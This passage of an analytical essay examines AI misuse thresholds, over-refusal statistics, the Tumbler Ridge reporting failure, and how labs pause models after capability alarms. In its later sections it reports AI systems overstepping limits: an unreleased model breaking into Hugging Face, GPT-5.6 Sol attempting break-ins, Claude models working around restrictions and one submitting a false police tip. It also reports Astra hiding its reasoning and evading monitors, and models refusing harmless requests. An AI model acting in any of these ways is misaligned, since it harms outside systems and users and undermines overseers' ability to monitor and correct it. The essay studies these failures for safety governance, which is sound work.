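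Stricter refusals don't always make a model much safer. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often Claude models declined to engage with biological sequences, some of which coded for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 82.8% of the toxins and Claude Opus 4.8 declined 76.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. But Sonnet 5 also declined 37.6% of the harmless sequences, almost six times Opus 4.8's 6.6%. A refusal also doesn't prove that a model recognised a toxin, since it may have declined because of the subject.

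### Why each harm needs its own threshold

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit weapons development, cyberattacks, violence and the promotion of self-harm in the same list as gambling and cheating at school. A single threshold for the whole list would either let through too much help with weapons or block too many legitimate requests for help with homework.

If monitoring misses an attempt to build a biological weapon, thousands of people could die, and few users need detailed help with dangerous pathogens. Both facts favour a very low alarm threshold.

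In cybersecurity, a false alarm can be dangerous, because the person whose request gets blocked may be repairing a hospital's software. In July 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them in real attacks, so it aimed its safeguards at large-scale malicious use and allowed everyday security work. The case for blocking more requests grows stronger as models get better at attacks. In September, Anthropic said it was using a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, which means blocking more requests that are probably harmless, because of the model's greater cyber ability.

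Violence is different because violent people rarely lack information. Blocking one answer may prevent very little, and novelists, historians and gamers often write about killing. The useful evidence is usually about intent, and it builds up slowly. In OpenAI's hardest test conversations about violence and self-harm, typically no single message reveals the danger. A low threshold for watching an account further, with a much higher one for penalties, suits this kind of evidence better than a strict filter on each message.

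In self-harm cases, the user is the person in danger, and a ban could cut them off from help. If the response is a supportive reply and a crisis line number, a false alarm does almost no harm, so the threshold can be very low. Contacting a relative or an ambulance service is far more intrusive and needs stronger evidence. OpenAI also applies stricter thresholds to users it believes are under 18 for subjects such as eating disorders and sexual content.

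### When reviewers have too many flags

Reviewers can become the bottleneck even when every flag is real. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 21,000 hours, not counting other kinds of harm or cases that didn't end in a report.

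A small shortage of reviewers soon causes a long delay. If 500 flags arrive each day and reviewers can clear 450, the backlog reaches 1,500 after 30 days, and a new flag waits more than three days. That wait counts toward the response time in the lead-time rule.

Reviewers under pressure also make more mistakes, particularly when almost everything they see is harmless. In the earlier example, reviewers caught 770 of the 810 dangerous users who reached them. If overwork cut their catch rate from 95% to 70%, they would catch only 567. Suppose the company then raised the second classifier's threshold, so that it passed on 750 dangerous users and half as many harmless ones as before. If the lighter load restored the reviewers' 95% catch rate, they would catch about 710. A higher threshold can therefore reduce misses, which never happens with a detector on its own.

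A company that sets its threshold by how many cases its staff can handle has in effect let its staffing budget determine how much a missed case matters. It would do better to base the threshold on the harm misuse could cause and then hire enough reviewers. Until then, its existing reviewers can take cases in order of expected harm, so that a possible weapons case doesn't wait behind a thousand spam accounts.

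Somebody also has to take over when a reviewer is busy, as nobody did when Norfolk Southern's only analyst was dealing with three other trains. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends that developers decide in advance who reviews reports, how urgent cases are escalated and who can decide the penalty. It also recommends teaching reviewers the limits of the automated system, which should include how often its flags are wrong.

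### Privacy and trusted access

Whenever a flag reaches a human reviewer, that person may read a private conversation. In the invented example, human review straight after the first classifier would expose a million harmless users, and the second classifier reduces this to 10,000. This loss of privacy is part of the harm of a false alarm, even if the users never find out. Companies can reduce it by limiting who reads conversations and when. Microsoft's reviewers need a manager's approval for each period of access and must use secured workstations. In OpenAI's work against child abuse material, its experts look only after a classifier has flagged something.

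Adding up an account's behaviour is harder to reconcile with privacy because it requires the company to keep data. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the stated purposes are to catch new attacks and abuse spread over several requests, and to reduce false alarms. Some business customers have contracts under which the AI company stores nothing, so it has to rely more on judging each of their requests as it arrives. With less evidence per decision, it will either miss more misuse or block more legitimate requests.

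Trusted-access programmes separate people whose work looks dangerous from people who have no evident reason to do such work. If half of the 10,000 harmless users still flagged after the second classifier were biologists who moved to a vetted programme, the share of dangerous users among the remaining flagged users would rise from 7.5% to about 14%. The company could then be stricter with the general public and more lenient with the biologists. OpenAI also has Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

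An alarm threshold can block a lot of legitimate work. OpenAI tested Astra on writing proof-of-concept exploits, short programs that show a software flaw is real. Defenders use them to decide what to repair first. The model completed 2.4% of these tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the company's setting for vetted defenders. The standard threshold had blocked almost all of this work for everyone, including defenders.

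Vetting also has drawbacks. An established laboratory can prove what it does more easily than an independent researcher or a student can, so some people with a good reason for access are left out. OpenAI partly addresses this by letting individuals apply for cyber access by verifying their identity. Trusted accounts are also more valuable to steal, because the system blocks fewer of their requests. OpenAI lists compromised accounts among the threats it plans for, keeps monitoring vetted users and requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue. For these accounts, a sudden change in behaviour may be a better trigger than any single request, since the programme often allows the requests themselves.

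## After a misuse flag: review, bans and reports to the police

A ban stops someone from using one company's model, but it doesn't warn the people that user may be planning to hurt. The company has to decide separately whether to tell the police. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a user from British Columbia but did not contact the police. On February 10, 2026, the user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge.

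### The steps after a flag

The table sets out the process OpenAI describes in *Helping people when they need it most* and, more fully, in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

| Step | Who decides | Published test |
|---|---|---|
| First review | Trained reviewers | Whether the user broke the rules or may carry out violence |
| Ban | A small review team | Whether the user committed a "bannable offense" |
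| Blocking a returning user | OpenAI's detection system | Whether a banned person has opened another account |
| In-depth investigation | Not published | Signs of potentially serious harm in the real world |
| Report to the police | Not published | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others |

Reviewers read the flagged exchange and the conversation around it, and look for any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case.

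In October 2026 OpenAI announced two milder steps, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several chats end this way.

Mental health and behavioural experts help OpenAI assess difficult cases, but the company has not published whether a reviewer, a manager or an executive makes the final decision to call the police (last row of the table). This is the biggest gap in the table, and the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits depend largely on who made that decision.

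Some flags may lead to no response. In March 2026 a father sued Google over the death of his son, who had become attached to its Gemini chatbot. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) recounts the father's allegation that the account drew 38 flags for sensitive content in five weeks and that Google never restricted it. If so, lowering the threshold would only have produced more flags.

OpenAI treats suicide and self-harm differently from threats to others. In the earlier of its two posts, it wrote that it was not reporting self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. It directs these users to crisis lines, and it may alert parents who have linked their account to a teenager's.

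### What OpenAI has confirmed about Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI gave its main explanation of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26, 2026, about two weeks after the attack. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that its software detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a police report.

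The user then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but the company found this account only after the attacker's name became public. It then reported the account to the police.

The company also confirmed that it considered alerting the police in 2025, according to The Associated Press (2026). In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published an apology in a local newspaper for not alerting them.

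The word "imminent" seriously weakened the threshold. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who knew the date might have concluded in June 2025 that it wasn't imminent. Requiring imminence screens out early warnings, which leave the most time to act. A report that June would have given the Canadian police about eight months, compared with the 40 minutes between Salem and the East Palestine derailment.

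OpenAI had made imminence a condition. It is reasonable to consider imminence, because many people write about violence and never act, and a plan for tomorrow is usually better evidence of danger than a fantasy with no date. But these reasons support weighing imminence alongside other evidence rather than requiring it.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. A case can now qualify even if the user never discusses a target, a weapon or a time. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks on the thresholds in its automated systems. According to O'Leary, OpenAI would report the June 2025 account under the new criteria if it found the account today.

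An outsider who read only the two published tests could not have predicted that the same account would fail the earlier one and meet the later one. OpenAI's April 2026 post still requires an "imminent and credible risk", which is close to the earlier wording. The main differences are that "risk" has replaced "planning" and that reviewers have more room for judgement.

OpenAI had begun revising its criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter, so some of the changes probably came before the attack. O'Leary did not say that the company had re-examined accounts it had already banned. If OpenAI had applied the looser criteria to those accounts, it might have reported this one in time. Any operator that lowers a threshold should recheck its old cases against the new one, at least where the danger could still be present.

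OpenAI has since told the court that ChatGPT refused the user's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The figures support OpenAI's claim that the model often behaved as intended. But 1,800 refusals to one person also look like a strong warning sign, if many of them concerned violence. A system that counted refusals across a user's accounts could have sent the case back to a reviewer.

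### What the plaintiffs allege

The central allegation is that OpenAI's reviewers wanted to tell the police and its leaders overruled them. British Columbia makes this claim in its lawsuit, and so do the families. The families' law firm says about 12 employees urged a report to the police, according to Unpublished's *Canadian mother sues ChatGPT's owner, alleging AI chatbot encouraged her daughter’s suicide*. Michigan Public (2026) reported that one family alleges the original flag was for "gun violence activity and planning".

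No court has tested these claims. OpenAI has confirmed the review and its outcome, but O'Leary's letter does not mention what individual reviewers recommended. The Wall Street Journal reported that employees debated whether to call the police, which is consistent with the allegation but does not confirm it.

If the reviewers honestly judged that the case fell below the threshold, either the threshold or their reading of it was at fault. But if they recommended a report and executives refused, the escalation process failed, and a lower threshold would not have been enough. OpenAI would also need a rule setting out who can overrule a reviewer and requiring a written reason each time. O'Leary's list of changes covers the criteria but does not include such a rule.

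The parents of a badly wounded girl filed the first civil suit in March 2026. Seven families sued in federal court in San Francisco on April 29, and 30 people who had been present at the shooting followed on September 2. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that this last group accuses OpenAI's executives of putting the company's public image ahead of public safety. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation.

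British Columbia and a local school board filed their own suit on September 21. It was the 38th Tumbler Ridge case against OpenAI in that court, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026). The province wants to recover public costs such as policing, health care and a replacement school, but has not specified an amount. It argues that one call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the attack.

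According to Weichel (2026), *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, the province sued in California because OpenAI made its decision in the United States. OpenAI argues that the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve local policing, mental health treatment and gun regulation. OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat logs. On December 3 the judge rejected its request to keep the conversations secret and allowed only narrow redactions, though the parties still had to negotiate over the complete logs. The logs are the best evidence of whether the account met the threshold in June 2025, so it may soon be easier to settle what reviewers saw than who overruled whom.

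### Whether the duty to warn reaches an AI company

US law usually does not require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The plaintiffs rely on an exception from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. A patient at a university hospital had told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and he later did. The court held that when a therapist determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable person, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person.

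California wrote the rule into statute in 1985. A therapist there can now satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police. According to Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, 29 US states require therapists to warn or protect, 17 permit it, and four have no such rule.

No court had applied the duty to an AI company when British Columbia sued. In a motion that became public on December 7, OpenAI denied that it has the same special duty as a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. The comparison is weak in several ways. A therapist has professional training, knows the patient and sees a limited number of people. A reviewer at an AI company reads only part of a stranger's conversations and may have no clinical training. The user may also be writing fiction.

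The need for an identifiable victim may be a bigger obstacle. Lee, in *British Columbia is suing OpenAI*, writes that the province's case rests on a finding by OpenAI's safety team of a credible and specific threat against real people. That finding is only an allegation. If the user wrote about shooting people in general, a court that follows *Tarasoff* closely could find that OpenAI had nobody in particular to protect. Later courts have differed on this, and some have asked only whether the harm was foreseeable.

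Lior nevertheless sees a good case for a limited duty. Users have a weaker claim to confidentiality from a software company than from a therapist, so reporting them to the police is less of a breach. The facts of the Tumbler Ridge case are also fairly simple, because software flagged the account and people read it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has similarly argued that it had no duty in the case of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and that it could not have known what the attacker planned. The second argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI had reviewed the account and considered calling the police.

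A broad duty could backfire, however, because a company liable for whatever its reviewers learn would have an incentive to review less. Lior thinks courts would probably not accept such deliberate ignorance. British Columbia also claims that OpenAI publicly committed to detecting and reporting threats and then did so carelessly. If that claim succeeds, companies will have a reason to promise less in their safety policies, unless a law requires the promises. A duty that applies once a company's own staff have judged a user dangerous seems easier to defend than a duty to find every dangerous user.

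Even a clear duty to report would not settle whether a report would have prevented the harm. In the *Tarasoff* case, the doctors notified the campus police, who questioned the patient, thought he was rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. British Columbia is probably right that a call to the RCMP could have prevented the shooting, but the outcome would have depended on what officers did next and whether the effect lasted eight months.

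### What the referral figures show

OpenAI reported on October 30, 2026, that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or a little over two a day. If ChatGPT has 500 million users, that is about one referral for every 2.5 million of them. OpenAI reported 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of the year. It may therefore now send more conversations to the police on its own initiative than in response to official requests.

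The number of referrals is weak evidence of whether the threshold is in the right place. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI did not give the countries involved, the kinds of threat, the number of arrests or a total for any earlier quarter. Without a baseline, outsiders could not tell whether a rise to, say, 400 referrals next quarter came from more dangerous users, more users, a lower threshold or better detection.

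The number of referrals also doesn't measure false alarms or misses. To estimate false alarms, OpenAI would need to learn from the police how many of the 200 people posed a real danger. That is difficult even with their help, since a person who does nothing after a police visit may never have intended to act or may have been deterred by it. To estimate misses, OpenAI would need to know how many users it investigated but did not report, and how many of those later hurt someone. It could start by publishing the number of in-depth investigations, since 200 referrals from 250 investigations would suggest a very different process from 200 out of 20,000.

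OpenAI claims the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and links to two news stories in support. One is about a farmer in Brazil whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody, so he was arrested around June 20, and the referral can't be one of the 200 from the third quarter. He denies guilt through his lawyer. The referral may have saved his son's life, but the case doesn't yet establish that it did.

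OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026 and include anonymised examples of violence-related cases. OpenAI has not committed to publishing any particular statistics. Good examples could be more useful than totals, because they would show outsiders how reviewers interpret "imminent" and "credible". The most informative would be close calls that OpenAI decided not to report to the police.

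Anthropic has published less. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two reports to the police that became public in 2026. In August, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned him and told the San Francisco police. He said he had been joking, and the police had not arrested him by early September. About six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office and then that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, reviewers read them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

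Both users named a target and claimed to have a gun, so a report was reasonable in each case even if neither meant it. These easy cases give almost no information about what Anthropic does when a user's messages are disturbing but vague. As Brinsa notes, the company has not published a threshold or a deadline. In the San Francisco case, the man wrote on a Friday afternoon and Anthropic called the police at 9 a.m. the next Tuesday. A spokesperson described this as the process "working as intended", but more than three and a half days is a long time to wait if the threat is real. It is unclear whether the delay came from the software, the reviewers or the decision to call.

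Two public cases also can't show how often Anthropic makes such reports, or whether it reacts as readily when the target is a stranger as when the target is its own chief executive.

### Whether to lower the threshold

The case for a lower threshold is that a report can save lives and that the police can find out things an AI company can't. Specialists in threat assessment, who help police and schools judge whether someone is moving toward violence, distinguish between making a threat and posing one. To tell the difference, they need to know about the person's weapons, past behaviour and recent life. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had posted elsewhere online about mental health problems, drugs and weapons, according to a New York Times investigation that Lior cites. OpenAI's reviewers would not normally see such posts, but an investigator could read them alongside the chats.

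But predicting violence is hard even for trained therapists, and violent people are so rare among a chatbot's users that most additional reports will concern someone harmless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company makes 200 reports, that 1 in 100 concerns someone who would otherwise kill, and that the police prevent half of those attacks. The reports prevent one attack and bring 198 harmless people to police attention. The company then lowers its threshold and makes 1,800 more reports, of which only 1 in 1,000 concerns a future killer. These prevent about one more attack but bring about 1,800 more harmless people to police attention.

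Many people would accept even the second bargain if a police contact meant a polite phone call, but perhaps not if it meant armed officers at the door or weeks in a cell. The company can't control how the police respond, and the same report may lead to a welfare check in one country and prison in another. It can at least give the police both sides of the conversation, which investigators need to judge whether they are reading a plan, a story or an exchange that the model itself encouraged. The Brazilian man's lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over only what the man wrote, without ChatGPT's replies.

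Privacy is the main civil liberties objection. A company can report more threats only if its software and staff examine more conversations, and people tell chatbots about their health, relationships and legal problems. Lior warns that an overly broad duty to report could encourage companies to watch users on the government's behalf, which might in some cases violate the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches.

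A lower threshold could also stop people from seeking help. Someone with frightening thoughts about hurting others may tell a chatbot before telling a doctor, and ChatGPT can then recommend treatment. If users expect that disclosing such thoughts will bring the police, some will keep quiet or go elsewhere, though nobody has good figures on how many. According to OpenAI, the Tumbler Ridge attacker disliked a newer version of ChatGPT that gave more cautious answers, wrote about switching to another AI model, and cut their use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. One company's caution can therefore push a dangerous user toward another company that is unaware of the earlier warning signs. A ban carries the same risk, which is a reason to decide about a police report at the same time.

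On balance, the case for relaxing "imminent" is stronger than the case for relaxing "credible". If companies report only attacks that are close, the police miss warnings when they would be most useful. The credibility requirement limits how many harmless people are reported, and a company that drops it will flood the police with reports they can't follow up. A user who has a specific target and access to a gun but no date should probably be reported, but someone who writes violent stories every night shouldn't be, unless something else suggests a real plan.

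Companies can also contact someone other than the police. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. In April it announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. A parent or trusted contact may know whether the user is joking, and a worried call from a relative does far less harm than a wrongful arrest. But the contact may be the intended victim, and the feature works only for people who set it up in advance. The Tumbler Ridge attacker, who was 18 at the time of the shooting, had identified as a minor in the chats, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI banned the attacker's account in June 2025, a few months before it introduced parental controls that autumn.

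## After a capability alarm: who can delay or stop a model

An alarm about a model's abilities can delay a product that the whole company is waiting for, while the response to a misuse flag affects one user. The company's most senior people therefore decide what to do after a capability alarm.

### From the test to the decision

At Anthropic, internal specialists assess the risks and draft a report. Colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The draft and the internal criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the model. Anthropic informs its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards, but needs their approval if its case rests heavily on marginal risk. The policy doesn't explain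 what happens if the two officers disagree.

OpenAI's process has an extra layer. Staff run automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests a model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper work, such as a laboratory study. If it decides the model has crossed the threshold, it reviews a second report on the safeguards and recommends what to do.

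At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The same leadership appoints the members of the company's Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and picks its chair. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

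OpenAI's framework does not require a particular team to run the tests. This became more important in August 2026, when the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, when a model reaches an alert threshold, staff write a response plan and one or more corporate bodies approve it. The framework names Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council as examples. Because these are only examples, an outsider can't tell which of the councils could have held back Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after it reached its alert threshold. The September 2025 version extended the company's review of safety cases (structured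 arguments that a risk is acceptable) from public launches to large-scale internal use of models that are very good at AI research.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends | Internal specialists | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who write the response plan |
| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated person | One or more internal councils |
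| Role of the board | Learns afterwards; approves in some cases | Can review and reverse | Not specified |

None of the three frameworks lets the person who ran the test stop a release alone.

### How many people must agree to stop

The number of people who must agree to stop a model works like a threshold. Suppose three senior people, judging independently, each recognise a dangerous model 70% of the time and wrongly object to a safe one 5% of the time. If any one of them can stop a release, they stop 97% of the dangerous models and 14% of the safe ones. If all three have to agree, they stop only 34% of the dangerous models, but almost none of the safe ones. In practice they all read the same report, so their mistakes would often coincide and the difference between the two rules would be smaller.

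A company could let its lead tester put a release on hold for a short time, say three days. Only a senior person could end the hold early, and only with written reasons. The hold is short because a company will understandably not want one tester to be able to block a product for months. In the example, if each of the three had this power, false alarms would delay a release by less than half a day on average. Railroads already work this way, since the crew stops the train before anyone argues about what to do next.

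### What happens while a result is unclear

Tests often give unclear results, so what happens by default matters as much as who makes the final decision. Under Anthropic's current policy, an unclear result doesn't by itself stop a model. If a model crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic commits to delaying it in two situations. In one, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the other, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Anthropic may also pause in other situations, but someone has to decide to do so.

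OpenAI has adopted a stricter default for alarms about model behavior during training and internal tests. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring in stages, much like the company's checks for misuse. If the automated checks find that a model has probably broken a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

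OpenAI's rule rightly favors pausing when the evidence is uncertain. Norfolk Southern did the opposite at Salem, where the train kept going after a sudden-jump alert because the reading was uncertain. OpenAI's rule is still weak because it relies on a person to carry out the pause, and its wording is "expected to" rather than "must".

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. The teams then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a model could continue for an hour. That would be fast enough to interrupt a five-hour network attack, like GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on the UK test range, but too slow to prevent a model from deleting data or sending a message.

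By November, OpenAI had automated more of the process of stopping a model. It can stop research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction, and software halts training automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Because the stop itself is so fast, nearly all of the remaining delay comes from people deciding whether to order one.

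Neither company has a comparable deadline for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic has to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. But the 30 days run from that determination, so Anthropic could take two months after a test result to decide and still publish on time.

### Written reasons, dissent and drills

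Written reasons make it harder to ignore an alarm quietly. OpenAI records its advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and it publishes its reasons for major releases. However, its framework doesn't require the chief executive to disclose that a release went against the group's advice. Anthropic's board and Trust receive the specialists' internal criticism along with the report. Later reports must also discuss whether past decisions to use certain powerful models internally still seem reasonable.

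Both companies let staff report suspected breaches of their frameworks. Anthropic's procedure is more detailed. Staff can report anonymously and choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, staff must be able to take it to a board member. The policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive, who makes the final decision jointly with the officer. In March 2026 Anthropic also published a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

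These channels are designed for reporting broken rules. An employee who thinks the chief executive followed the procedure but misjudged the danger has no violation to report, and needs a way to register the disagreement before the decision. The employee also needs access to the evidence. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, a change meant to protect sensitive information as the company grows. The change is reasonable for security, but fewer people may know enough to object.

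When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it gave safety drills a lower priority and turned to continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards. Red-teaming can show that a monitor catches a bad action, but it may not show whether the person on call will wake up, have the authority to pause an expensive training run, and use it. A company can test this by sending a realistic false alert at 3 a.m. and timing the response. OpenAI's two 30-minute limits would be easy to check this way.

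### The "Critical" rating for Astra

OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development at the Critical level for cybersecurity until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 version set out security controls only for the lower level, High. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

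OpenAI reached its "cannot rule out" judgement about GPT-6 Astra on the evening of August 6, 2026, and announced it the next day. In response, it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and extended its monitoring to all the model's work as an agent. It also planned to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

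OpenAI had already slowed down after a different unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test in July. At the time, OpenAI did not monitor every training run and test in which models used tools. After the break-in, it suspended all research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet through tools, then let them resume one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning, a major stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned run until August 28.

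On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

Whether this met the framework's requirement is debatable. OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra, but allowed work that satisfied the new controls to continue. However, it had listed those controls, including isolated test environments, encryption and restricted network access, so it could argue that it had specified a Critical standard and that the halt no longer applied.

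But OpenAI was still defining and introducing the controls over the following weeks, without first updating the framework. It was still rewriting the framework on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had set the threshold in advance but worked out much of the response after a model reached it, which gave the company a lot of freedom to decide what response would be enough.

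OpenAI's response was still substantial. It accepted delays to its largest training run and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. It also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of these tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI later cautioned in a note to Astra's system card that not observing failures does not establish that a model is reliable everywhere.

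Much of OpenAI's monitoring depends on reading the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in that reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A rule that pauses a model within 30 minutes of an alert has no effect if the model avoids triggering the alert.

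GPT-6.2 Astra later received the same Critical rating, and the UK AI Security Institute's results in December supported the rating for both models. The halt requirement can work only once, because it applies only until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard. For later models, the rating leads to a review of the safeguards instead of a halt. The framework has no level above Critical, so even a model that is much better at hacking can't cross another cyber threshold unless OpenAI adds one.

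Elliston is the closest comparison among the rail accidents, though OpenAI did much better. In both cases the test worked and the right people heard the result. The dispatchers at Elliston then let the train continue at full speed, while OpenAI slowed down, inspected its safeguards and wrote stricter rules as it went. OpenAI's remaining weakness is that it hadn't written those rules earlier.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

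Six months before the Astra announcement, OpenAI faced a complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had released it without the safeguards against misalignment that the company's framework requires at the High level. These safeguards protect against a model that causes harm by itself, without a malicious user. The complaint had legal weight because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks.

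OpenAI replied that it had complied, Fortune reported at the time. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had agreed.

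The framework's text mostly supports the Midas Project. Its column of required safeguards calls for High-standard protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use, with no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk. Another table lists a misalignment report as the response if a model is rated High in any tracked category.

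OpenAI could have made a better argument based on an appendix to the framework. The appendix lists several ways to show that a model is safe from misalignment, including evidence that it can't act autonomously. On that reading, the requirement did apply to GPT-5.3-Codex, but the company could have met it by showing that the model lacked autonomy.

On the first reading, the requirement applies only if the model is autonomous, so a company with weak tests can report that it found no autonomy and do nothing more. On the second, a company can meet the requirement by showing that the model lacks autonomy, so weak tests are a reason to add other safeguards. The second reading is safer and fits the text better.

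These safeguards are supposed to prevent events like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened five months later. The break-in shows that OpenAI needed such protection during internal testing as well as after release, though it involved a different model and so doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous in February.

OpenAI's case resembles the weak response that Norfolk Southern wrote into its alert codes, where the choice of code determined whether a train needed an inspection. The safeguards OpenAI's model needed depended on how the company interpreted one phrase, and the company also wanted to release the model. The same dispute could arise at Anthropic, whose policy has the Responsible Scaling Officer make such judgement calls. A company could reduce the problem by asking an outside body to interpret unclear rules before a release, or by following the stricter reading until it has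 rewritten them.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude models had acted in unintended ways on real websites, some run by US government agencies, both in tests and in the company's own work. In most cases the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

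In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model then about nine months old, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to October coverage in Fortune and The Business Times.

This incident would not have triggered any capability threshold, because sending a message through a website takes very little skill and Anthropic's thresholds concern catastrophes. The harm came from giving a model with modest capabilities access to the real internet, so the relevant alarm would have been one that goes off when any model takes an unauthorised action on an outside system.

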